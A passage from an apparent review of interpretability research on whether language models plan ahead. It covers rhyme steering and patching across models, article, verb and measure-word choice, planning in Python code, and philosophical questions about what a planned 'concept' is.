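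Maar and colleagues also found that newline steering worked well in Gemma3 27B. The only other model where it had a strong effect was Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads in layers 30 and 31 that carry the rhyme from the newline into the second line. They left the model unsteered but gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. Then they measured how far the model's next-token prediction moved towards the steered choice.

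For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered one favoured "sun and rain". The two heads alone produced 89% of this shift, and between 59% and 93% across the four couplets analysed. The researchers had chosen positions where steering made a large difference, so these figures may not be typical. The heads attended to the last word and the newline throughout the second line but usually affected the choice of token only near the end of that line, as in the Qwen-3 circuit.

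The two studies describe different stages of a possible route for rhyme information. The five attention heads in Ma and Rui's study move it to the newline, and the two in Maar and colleagues' study move it from there to the second line. Nobody has yet traced both stages in the same model.

Even Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme from either the newline or the last word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the newline or only the last word, the model could still rhyme and did well on the regeneration test. It scored highest on regeneration with both available and failed only when they blocked both. This is compatible with the handoff, because patching shows where the model normally gets the rhyme, and the model may still be able to rhyme when that source is blocked.

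### The newline in a small model

Jacopin ran a patching test on Gemma 2 2B, which Nainani and colleagues had found to improvise the carrot couplet. The model wrote the last line of a four-line poem. Jacopin paired poems that were identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line, then replaced the newline's hidden state in every layer with the one from the other poem. The two poems' newline states differed, but replacing one with the other had no detectable effect on the rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model produced its own correct rhyme in only about 30% of lines, so even fully successful patching could have switched only a minority of them.

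Steering at the same newline had a strong but very brief effect. When Jacopin suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added a feature for "around", 703 of 720 lines began with "around". One of them, "Around the beach he soon found out", still kept the original "-out" rhyme.

Adding the feature raised the number of line endings that rhyme with "around" from 21 to 38, but these counts included lines that just repeated "around" at the end. Without those lines, the counts were 17 and 23, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. An added feature can therefore inflate a measure of planning just by making the model repeat a word.

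In an earlier paper, Jacopin had tried six other ways to redirect the rhymes of Gemma 2 2B, including steering with average differences and activation patching, and none worked. Jacopin first concluded that only cross-layer transcoders could reveal planning. The paper's July 2026 correction limits the claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues' results.

### Differences between tests and differences between models

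The table compares the main interventions. "Forward" means the line ended in the new rhyme, and "backward" means the line's earlier words made that rhyme more likely.

| Study | Model | Position | Method | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line | Steering with average differences | Near the normal rhyming rate in most models | Yes, by the regeneration test |
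| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Newline | Steering with average differences | Slightly weaker than at the last word | Yes, by the regeneration test |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | End of first line | Steering with rhyme features | About 40% | No clear gain in the context-licensing test |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Last word; newline | Patching all layers | 85%; 67% | Not tested |
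| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B | Last word; newline | Patching all layers | 76%; 1% | Not tested |
| Ma and Rui | Llama-3.1-70B | Last word; newline | Patching all layers | 75%; 2% | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Newline | Patching all layers | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching | Not tested |

The percentages in the "forward" column depend heavily on the method. When Ma and Rui steered Gemma-3-27B at the newline, the new rhyme appeared in 85–95% of lines across layers 30 to 40, compared with a peak of 63% when they patched one layer at the same position. Qwen-3 14B switched rhymes about 40% of the time when Hanna and Ameisen changed selected features, but 63% of the time when Ma and Rui replaced the last word's whole hidden state. So gaps of this size between studies don't show that one model plans more than another.

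The disagreement about backward planning also seems to come mainly from differences between the tests, since Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Hanna and Ameisen about Qwen-3 models of the same size. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from the steering methods.

The role of the newline does differ between models. Ma and Rui found the same contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with both patching and steering, and Maar and colleagues independently found that Gemma3 27B was one of the exceptions. They also found a feature for "-ight" words in Gemma2 9B that tends to be active on the newline after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still to come, but not on the newline after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active on newlines.

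Size doesn't explain which models use the newline, because Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B does not. Tokenization doesn't seem to explain it either. Qwen and Llama models merge a newline and the comma before it into one token, but the first lines that Maar and colleagues print don't end in a comma, and newline steering was still weak in those families. Something in the design or training of the two Gemma models may be responsible, but none of these studies identifies it.

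## Do models plan words outside poetry?

Rhyme gives a model an unusual reason to prepare for a word in advance, but ordinary grammar sometimes gives it a reason too, over a much shorter distance. Choosing "an" rather than "a" before "accountant" is about the smallest possible test of backward planning, in which a planned word affects the words before it, and unlike the wording of a line of verse, the choice has a right answer.

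### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, 353 of which call for "a" and 105 for "an". They recorded which token Qwen-3 models of different sizes predicted after prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is".

Every model predicted "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but this is weak evidence of planning, since a model that always predicted "a" would get all of them right. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a". Recall of "an" (the share of "an" cases that the model got right) improved steadily in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and passed 80% at 14 billion. The smaller models could often find the noun that the description called for, since they generally produced it when the researchers supplied the correct article.

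In the attribution graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and strengthened features that promote "an". To test this on all the examples, Hanna and Ameisen selected planning features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the later noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten strongest example texts. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

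Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely, but almost only when the correct article was "an". Zeroing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm, but multiplying them didn't help.

The difference between the articles makes sense because "a" is a good guess for a model with no information about the noun. If zeroing removes that information, the model defaults to "a", which may still be correct. About as many planning features were active before "a" as before "an", so the models seem to represent both kinds of noun early, but they need that information only to choose "an" over the strong default. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, most of the "a" cases therefore aren't backward planning, even if the model already represents the noun. They resemble "The capital of Texas is Austin", where "is" doesn't depend on "Austin".

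The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active in the "an" cases they got wrong than in those they got right, and amplifying those few features often corrected the article.

### Simpler ways to get the article right

A feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly, if its direction overlaps with the one that promotes "an". The model would then not need a separate step from noun to article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which left only the direct route. The effects became much smaller, and multiplying the planning features by five now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore passes through later features, probably including those that promote "an".

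They also used the planning features to steer models as they continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This supports their reply, because a feature that directly raised the probability of "an" should have done so in a story too. But it also means that representing a noun doesn't always make a model prepare an article for it. The context may have to call for one already.

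Another objection is that the model might store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word that spans several tokens. Starting to write it would then involve no more planning than starting any other word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose the right verb in "there is 1 dog left", where the number comes from a subtraction and a stored phrase seems much less plausible.

An experiment by Kim and Lee is better evidence against the explanation that models recall stored phrases, although they designed it for a different purpose. They created artificial tokens whose vectors statistically resembled those of real words but matched none of them. They put each token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had three small models translate the sentence into English. Changing only the part of the vector that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds switched the models'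 preference between "a" and "an". The models had never encountered these tokens, so they could not have memorised which article to use. However, the noun was already in the prompt, so the models only had to anticipate where it would go.

### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen ran similar tests with verbs and with Spanish articles:

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Later word | Results for the rarer form |
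|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | "an": never predicted by the two smallest models; recall above 80% at 14B |
| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | "is": recall just below chance at 4B; perfect from 8B |
| "el" or "la" | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | "la": recall never above 60% |

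The smaller models often subtracted correctly but used the wrong verb, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". As with the articles, changing the planning features mainly affected the rarer form, "is".

The researchers also forced the models to use the wrong verb. The smaller models still gave the correct number. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which were best at preparing for a number, often changed it to match the verb, writing "1" after "is" even when the subtraction gave a different answer.

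The Spanish results were weaker. The models had few planning features for the nouns, and some of these were for the English word. Changing the planning features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish.

Qwen-3 is much better at Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers took ten sentences that each called for a different measure word, then suppressed one sentence's planning features and added another's. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect, so the direct route matters more here than for "an". Some measure words may be close enough in meaning to their nouns for the direct route to work.

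### Article choice in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues tested how models choose between "a" and "an", using the same 23 models they had steered towards new rhymes. They chose 20 nouns and paired those that take "an" with those that take "a", such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they wrote 13 questions to calculate steering vectors and five to test them. They then steered each model at a single token near the end of a question, before it began to answer.

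In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common in the answers and "an" less common, and steering towards a noun that takes "an" did the reverse. The target noun also appeared more often. But when a question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question about the target noun would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer.

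Maar and colleagues conclude that the models plan backward from the answer to the article. However, the nouns in each pair differ in both meaning and article, so the steering vector may contain a preference for one article regardless of the noun. A model pushed towards "a" would then be more likely to write "heart" than "eye" only because "heart" fits the article.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B helps distinguish between these possibilities. In one question, four of seven keys are lost, and the model has to say how many are left. The answer begins "Now there", and the model normally continues with "are 3". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". So the steering must have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

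Steering worked unusually well on that question, though. Across the test questions, steering from 3 to 1 produced "is" and "1" only about 9% of the time each. Steering from 1 to 3 produced "are" in more than half of cases but never "3". In that direction, the vector could change the verb without changing the number, as we would expect if it partly encoded the verb itself.

Models also don't seem to have a single general planning mechanism. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions, for which a different head seems important. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn separate mechanisms for separate tasks, starting with those that reduce the training loss most. If so, a model that plans ahead to choose between "a" and "an" may still write couplets without planning the rhyme.

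### Steering a story towards a word

Articles and verbs come immediately before the word they depend on. To test planning over slightly longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen reused features from a few couplets, where they had found that each feature represented a specific upcoming word. They set these features to three, five or seven times their usual strength while models continued fragments of children's stories.

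In one story, a girl named Mia "saw a cat and started to follow it". Turning up a "night" feature changed this to "saw a cat in the night", and turning up a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "recurring dream" and "American dream". Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely did so in a coherent sentence.

The objection about stored units is harder to dismiss here, because "American dream" and "in the night" are common phrases that a model could retrieve whole. "Had a recurring dream" is slightly better evidence of planning, but it still covers only a few words.

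### A search procedure for any text

In all these tests, the researchers knew in advance which word to look for. Nainani and colleagues designed a procedure that searches a model's output for planned words, and applied it to Gemma-2-2B. For each token the model is about to write, it applies their criteria for a planning feature as follows:

1. Circuit discovery: the procedure finds a small set of features that can largely reproduce the model's prediction when all the others are zero. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens offers over 40 million combinations of feature and position. This step leaves 20,000 to 30,000.
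2. Future-token encoding: it keeps only the features that promote a token the model goes on to write later. It groups features that promote the same token at the same layer and position, with about 50 in an average group.
3. Precursor influence: it steers against each group at several strengths. A group passes if it meets the remaining criteria, which include the disappearance of the later token.
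4. Labelling: for groups that pass, it searches backwards for the earliest position where the features have this effect. If features affect the later token only just before the model writes it, the procedure classes them as improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvised its "crunchy habit" line because no features passed both tests at any point in the line. They then looked through the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit" by hand. One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, which is consistent with improvisation. However, the search could have missed a plan, because the features covered only the MLP blocks and came from autoencoders trained on the base model, while the couplet came from the instruction-tuned model.

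### Planning in Python programs

Nainani and colleagues also ran the procedure on 60 short Python problems that the tuned model had solved. The results were clear for only 24 of them, and they compared the base and tuned models on those 24. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, and they found no rule that predicted which it would do.

The clearest example of planning comes from a problem that asks for the largest number that a list of digits can form. The model's solution begins with `digits.sort()`. Just before the model wrote "digits", features in layer 17 were already promoting "sort". When the researchers suppressed these features, the model began with `max_num = 0` instead, then looped through the list and returned the largest single digit. This program is sensible but gives the wrong answer, so the intervention seems to have changed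 the model's approach without scrambling its output. Writing "digits" also prepares for "sort", much as writing "an" prepares for "accountant".

Another example suggests that the procedure is too permissive, at least about when a plan begins. The problem asks for the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues report that suppressing features for the "2" in this formula made the model write an incorrect recursive function. They trace the plan back to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". But a hidden state at "find" can't contain information about the words after it, including "tetrahedral", so the feature there can't have been a plan for this formula, though it may have affected the output.

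The same problem may affect a third example, in which the model sorts a list by the second item in each entry. The procedure traces this plan to a feature at the word "sorted" in the network's first layer, where the model has barely combined the word with its context. Suppressing that feature could work partly by erasing the model's representation of the word "sorted".

### What instruction tuning changes

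On the largest-number problem, the base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for "max" where the tuned version had features for "sort", and it wrote a wrong program that never sorted the digits. Suppressing the tuned model's "sort" features made it write the same wrong program. Nainani and colleagues concluded from this and other cases that tuning refines existing plans.

Whether instruction tuning helps seems to depend on the task. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters predicted "an" somewhat better than the tuned versions did. The tuned models were much better at predicting "is", even though the base models could also do the subtraction. The researchers suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning. On this view, tuning improves planning only on the kinds of task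 it covers.

### Larger models and longer outputs

Kim and Lee repeated their steering experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. Steering towards the other kind of initial sound changed the article in 86% of cases, about as often as in their small models. In similar experiments, steering switched the French article between "le" or "la" and "l'" in 75% of cases, and the Italian article between "un" and "uno" in 66%. However, the effect in Llama-3.3-70B appeared only in the last few of its 80 layers, so steering may have changed the article directly, as in the small models.

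Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, so researchers can use them to test for planning over much longer distances. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on their 12 tasks. They trained probes on hidden states along the chain of thought to predict the final answer, the length of the reasoning and the next eight tokens.

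In one task, the model had to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probes predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability they gave the correct answer jumped to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned chain of reasoning.

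The probes also lost accuracy as they predicted tokens further ahead, much as Ma and Rui's probes did on ordinary text. The main exceptions were tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, which makes later tokens easy to predict without a plan.

The accuracy of length predictions also depended on the task. They were good for counting digits, where a longer input needs longer reasoning, but poor for finding a route between two points, where the length of the reasoning depends on the route rather than the size of the input. This strengthens the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' probes could predict response length partly from clues in the prompt.

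Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic" planning horizon. But the counting task is a demanding test of planning, because a model can't represent the answer before it has done the counting. It could still plan to go through the digits one by one without knowing the final count. The study also used only probes, so it can't show whether early impressions of an answer influence the reasoning that follows.

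## What do researchers mean by "concept", and is a planned item one?

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning allows the planned item to be a "token or concept". Every model has a fixed list of tokens, so it is clear what a token is. But researchers use "concept" for at least five different things, each with its own procedure for finding one. Whether a model that prepares for "rabbit" has planned a concept depends partly on which of these they mean.

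### Five working definitions

In much of the planning research, a concept is the label researchers give a sparse feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough. Sharkey and colleagues explain that such labels can mislead because people tend to find ideas they already have, and can often find a plausible theme even for an arbitrary direction. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people what certain directions in BERT, an early language model, stood for, the answers differed dramatically depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

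A label can also be too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations that contained no written sums. In one citation of the journal *Polymer*, the volume number was 36. Adding that to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers substituted features for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Someone who saw only the citations might have labelled the feature "academic references", and the researchers needed an intervention to confirm its part in the arithmetic.

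Labels also tend not to distinguish what activates a feature from what the feature makes the model write. Hanna and Ameisen accepted either when they searched for planning features. They add that the features they found seem simply to represent the planned word, in planning contexts and elsewhere. The term "planning feature" therefore describes what a feature does at one position in one text, and gives little information about what it represents.

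For researchers who use probes, a concept is the class that a probe separates from other classes. Maar and colleagues trained a probe to classify hidden states by rhyme family, then used the difference between its weights for "-ick" and "-ore" to steer Gemma2 9B. After a first line about a house of "reddish brick", the steered model wrote that the house stood "defying winter's core", so the probe had clearly learned something relevant to rhyme. But a probe can only sort hidden states into categories the researcher chose. The families "-ick" and "-ore" differ in vowel, final consonant and spelling, so a probe that separates them can't show which of these differences the model uses.

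Researchers also use "concept vector" for the averaged differences used in steering, which can capture accidental features of the training lines. Maar and colleagues found that too many of their training lines for some rhyme families ended in the same word. If most "-ight" lines end in "night", their average is partly a direction for "night". They replaced the lines and found that balanced sets gave better steering vectors. Steering worked in the most capable models with only a few lines, or even a single pair. But a vector made from one pair of lines also contains the difference between their topics, and only tests on other lines can show which part of the vector affects the output.

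A fourth usage counts a feature as a concept if the model uses it in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features as multilingual, of which 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. They also compared paragraphs with their translations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on the two versions at some layer, the overlap is

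$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The middle layers shared more features across languages than the first and last layers did, and Claude shared more than a smaller model. This is good evidence that the features don't depend on one spelling. But English is still the default output, and many of the shared features for largeness push more strongly towards "large" or "big" than towards their equivalents in other languages. This definition also leaves out anything that translation doesn't preserve, including every rhyme.

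Finally, researchers can start from the vocabulary and give each token a direction. The simplest version is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it measures only the state's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers, which the Jacobian lens is meant to capture. The vocabulary limits what either method can find. An idea that takes three tokens to express has no direction of its own, and the financial and river meanings of "bank" share one direction.

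All five methods usually treat a concept as a direction in the hidden states, where a longer vector in that direction means more of the concept. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the claim that some concepts work this way from the stronger claim that all of them do. The success of probes and steering supports the weaker claim, but researchers have found models for which the stronger one is false. If a model stores a planned item in some other form, all five methods could miss it.

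### Why sparse features aren't unique

A sparse autoencoder represents a hidden state $h$ as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large list, or dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and most of the activations $z_i$ are zero. Different dictionaries can represent the same states equally well, so we can't assume that any one of them lists the model's own concepts.

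Suppose a model's hidden states for "light" and "night" are

$$h_{\text{light}}=s+a,\qquad h_{\text{night}}=s+b,$$

where $s$ carries their shared sound and $a$ and $b$ carry everything else. One dictionary could contain $s$, $a$ and $b$, with two features active on each word. Another could contain just $s+a$ and $s+b$, with one feature active on each. Both reproduce the states exactly. Training that rewards sparsity favours the second dictionary, which has no feature for the sound, even if the model's attention heads use $s$ to find a rhyme.

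Sharkey and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which, for example, a feature for words that begin with "e" is inactive on "elephant" because a separate "elephant" feature covers that case. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary may replace one feature for cats with several for different breeds. The features found also depend on the training texts. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text had one. Sharkey and colleagues regard this as a drawback in a method that people had hoped would find a network's fundamental units.

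The dictionaries also leave a lot out. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's hidden states with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that no unsupervised method can separate a network's states into meaningful parts without some prior assumption about their structure. More data or a better training method would therefore not remove the need to choose one. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are linear and sparse. Some popular designs add the assumption that a feature that is only slightly active is unlikely to matter.

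Comparing planned items between models is risky because the features come from dictionaries of different sizes. The planned "rabbit" in Claude comes from a dictionary with 30 million features across all its layers. Hanna and Ameisen's features for sounds in Qwen-3 come from dictionaries with 163,840 features per layer, and Maar and colleagues' feature for "-ight" words in Gemma2 9B comes from one with about 16,000 features for a single layer. If Claude appears to plan words while Gemma appears to plan sounds, the difference may come from the models or from the dictionaries.

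The best defence of sparse features is that they can be useful without being unique. Researchers use them to choose which directions to change, then make the change in the original model. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline altered Claude's line, and that result would stand even if another dictionary divided the same hidden state differently. Features can also reveal things that nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation, and a probe trained to confirm it might never have led them to the newline. Sharkey and colleagues accept that even a confused notion of a feature can be useful in practice. They cite a case in which a single feature's activity tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than a test's official labels did.

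Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position also supports this defence. They argue that every explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's theory and how much precision they need. On their view, choosing a dictionary to suit a purpose is a normal part of science, not a particular flaw of autoencoders.

But this supports a claim like "this direction influences the last word", not the stronger claim that "rabbit" is one of the units Claude itself computes with. The stronger claim would need several dictionaries or quite different methods to converge on the same unit. The "mouse" experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provides only some of the support needed. Their edited description changed "habit" and "carrots" as well as "rabbit", so the result does little to show where one unit ends and the next begins.

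### What philosophers require

Philosophers have mostly asked what a system must be able to do with a concept, whatever the concept looks like inside. A first step is to ask when an internal state represents anything at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activity $h(x)$ to represent a property $Z$ of an input $x$:

1. Information: the mutual information $I(h(x);Z)$ is high enough for a probe to predict $Z$ from $h(x)$.
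2. Use: removing that information makes the model worse at the relevant task.
3. Misrepresentation: patching in the information from an input that has $Z$ makes the model more likely to mistake $x$ for an input that has $Z$.

Planning researchers already ask whether a state carries information about something and whether the model uses that information. Misrepresentation is a less familiar criterion, under which a state can't represent something unless it could also be wrong about it. Ma and Rui's swap of "fear" for "fright" seems to meet this criterion for the rhyme cue, because the model rhymed as though the first line had ended in "fear" when it hadn't.

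It is less clear how the criterion applies to a planned word. When the model processes the newline, the line's last word doesn't exist yet, so the hidden state can't be right or wrong about it. If researchers add "green" and the line then ends in "green", the model hasn't made a mistake, because the added state helped produce the word it represents. The nearest equivalent to an error would be a plan that fails, such as a state for "rabbit" followed by a line that ends in "habit". Harding's criteria need some adjustment before they can cover plans, and a sensible first step would be to explain how plans fail.

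Even a state that meets all three criteria may not be a concept. Gareth Evans, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), also required that concepts recombine, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a rabbit is hungry, and who has the concept of being asleep, must also be able to think that a rabbit is asleep. Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), emphasised inference. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things, but it doesn't understand that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, so on Brandom's view it lacks the concept. Jerry Fodor, in *Concepts* (1998), insisted on recombination but denied that having a concept depends on drawing any particular inferences.

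Lindsey and colleagues ran experiments on Claude that bear on both requirements, though they did not design them for this purpose. In the task with opposites, they replaced the features for "opposite" with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in all three languages, and changing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the word and the language therefore behave like parts that can be recombined. But the synonym features needed about six times their usual activation, which suggests that the parts recombine less cleanly than the results imply.

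The clearest case of inference is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude answers "Austin", and the attribution graph includes features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". So the features for Texas link two facts, although the graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Swapping in features for places that aren't American states sometimes required a larger change. Evans's constraint applies equally to all places that have capitals, so Claude satisfies it only approximately here.

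"Small" and "Texas" therefore have a reasonable claim to be concepts in Claude. But that evidence doesn't concern planning, and the evidence that a planned "rabbit" is a concept is weaker. When Lindsey and colleagues added the "rabbit" feature to other poems, one line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" and another "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". The feature combines with new subjects, as Evans would require. The first line plausibly describes a rabbit, but chatting isn't associated with rabbits, so the second looks more like a word placed where the grammar allowed it.

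A better test would use the planning features in a task unrelated to verse. Researchers could ask Claude whether the long-eared animal in a riddle eats meat, without using the word "rabbit" in the prompt. If suppressing the features found at the newline made Claude worse at answering, Claude would be using the same representation to plan the word and to reason about the animal. If suppressing them made no difference, the features might only help to produce the word.

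A model can plan a rhyme sound without planning a concept in Brandom's sense, because nothing follows from "-ayed" in the way that being an animal follows from being a rabbit. Qwen-3's features for "-ayed" do carry information and affect the output, and a researcher can make them wrong by swapping in features from another couplet.

### Words, sounds and meanings

Four cases from the planning experiments suggest that the planned item isn't the same kind of thing everywhere.

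Adding Claude's "rabbit" feature in a poem that begins "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall" produced the line "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which Lindsey and colleagues include among their successful examples. "Hare" is close to "rabbit" in meaning but very different in sound and spelling. It also doesn't rhyme with "fall", so rhyme can't explain the choice. This suggests that the feature at least partly represents a kind of animal.

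A more mundane explanation is that a direction that raises the score of "rabbit" may also slightly raise the score of "hare", because words with similar meanings often have similar output vectors. The sampling rule would then occasionally pick "hare". We can't distinguish these possibilities from one line. Counting how many of the successful endings were "rabbit" and how many were words like "hare" would help a good deal.

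Qwen-3 seems to store units smaller than a word. Hanna and Ameisen found that the model represents "-ayed" with separate features, one for the vowel and one for the final "d". The tokens that activate such features most are often fragments of words, sometimes with different spellings of the same sound. This fits the model's rhyming of "stayed" with "laid", whose endings sound the same but are spelled differently.

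When Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a new rhyme, the vowel matched in up to 60% of cases and the whole rhyme in about 40%. This is weak evidence that steering can change the vowel without the consonant, because matching a vowel is easier than matching a whole rhyme, and unsteered models show a gap of the same size. A more informative test would combine the vowel feature from one couplet with the consonant feature from another. If "-ai-" and "-t" together made the model end its line in "late", the two sounds would be separate parts of the plan.

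The search rule also affected the results because it excluded any feature that responded mostly to a single word, so it was very unlikely to return one for "laid". The word features the researchers found in a few couplets, such as the one for "night", came from a separate search.

Besides Gemma2 9B's "-ight" feature, Maar and colleagues found one for words that rhyme with "deep". They took the difference between the two directions and added it at the newline after a line ending in "softly weep". The model produced an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The example lines in their paper end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might". The first three words relate to light or darkness but "might" does not, so sound describes what they share better than meaning does. The weak results from steering towards "night" or "light" alone also support this interpretation.

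Spelling could still explain some of this, because all four words end in the same letters. "White" and "bite" rhyme with "night" but don't end in those letters, while "weight" and "freight" do but don't rhyme with it. A feature for the sound should be active on the first pair, and a feature for the spelling on the second.

The Spanish case is weak evidence that the planned item is a meaning. Qwen-3 had few planning features for Spanish nouns such as "pulpo" (octopus), and some of those were for the English word. If the model plans the idea of an octopus, or the English word for it, that would help explain why it often got the article wrong, since the article depends on the gender of the Spanish noun. But the model's limited Spanish could explain the errors, whatever kind of thing it plans.

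The Spanish task suggests a useful approach, which is to work out what information a plan must contain or lead to from the words it affects. The model needs the first sound of "accountant" to choose "an", the noun's gender to choose "el" or "la", and a grammatical number (singular or plural) to choose "is" or "are". If the plan contained only meaning, the model could use it to choose the verb but would have to look up the noun's sound or gender before using it to choose an article.

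In Qwen-3, the plan for "accountant" seems to contain more than one kind of information. The features that Hanna and Ameisen ablated included one for accountants and one that promotes the fragment "acc". The fragment alone would be enough to determine that the article should be "an", without any information about the profession. Claude's newline token held a similar mixture of sounds and whole words, so a line could lose the rhyme but keep the meaning, as the "jaguar" line did. It may therefore be better to ask whether each part of a hidden state represents a word, a sound or a meaning than to ask this about the whole state.

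### Tests that would separate the readings

The readings predict different results for synonyms, translations, homophones, misspellings and words that span several tokens. In the table, "word" means the strictest version of the word reading, a plan for one particular vocabulary token.

| Test | If the plan is a word | If it is a sound | If it is a meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "rabbit" at the newline and count synonyms | "rabbit", with few synonyms | "rabbit" and "habit" | "rabbit", "hare" and "bunny" |
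| Add the same vector to a French poem | "rabbit", or no effect | French words with a similar ending | "lapin" |
| Add a vector for "hare", which has the homophone "hair" | "hare" only | "hare" or "hair", whichever suits the line | "hare" or "rabbit", but not "hair" |
| Check whether the "rabbit" feature is active on "rabit" and "rbabit" | On neither | On "rabit" only | On both, if the context makes the word clear |
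| Steer towards "despair", which Gemma2 splits into "des" and "pair" | More words that begin with "des" | More words that rhyme with "air" | "despair" or "anguish", about as reliably as for a one-token word |

Claude's "green" feature is active on misspellings of the word, which is evidence against a plan tied to one token, because a misspelt word usually splits into different tokens. But a typical misspelling preserves both the sound and the meaning, so this doesn't show which of the two the feature represents. To test that, researchers would need misspellings that change the sound but leave the word recognisable.

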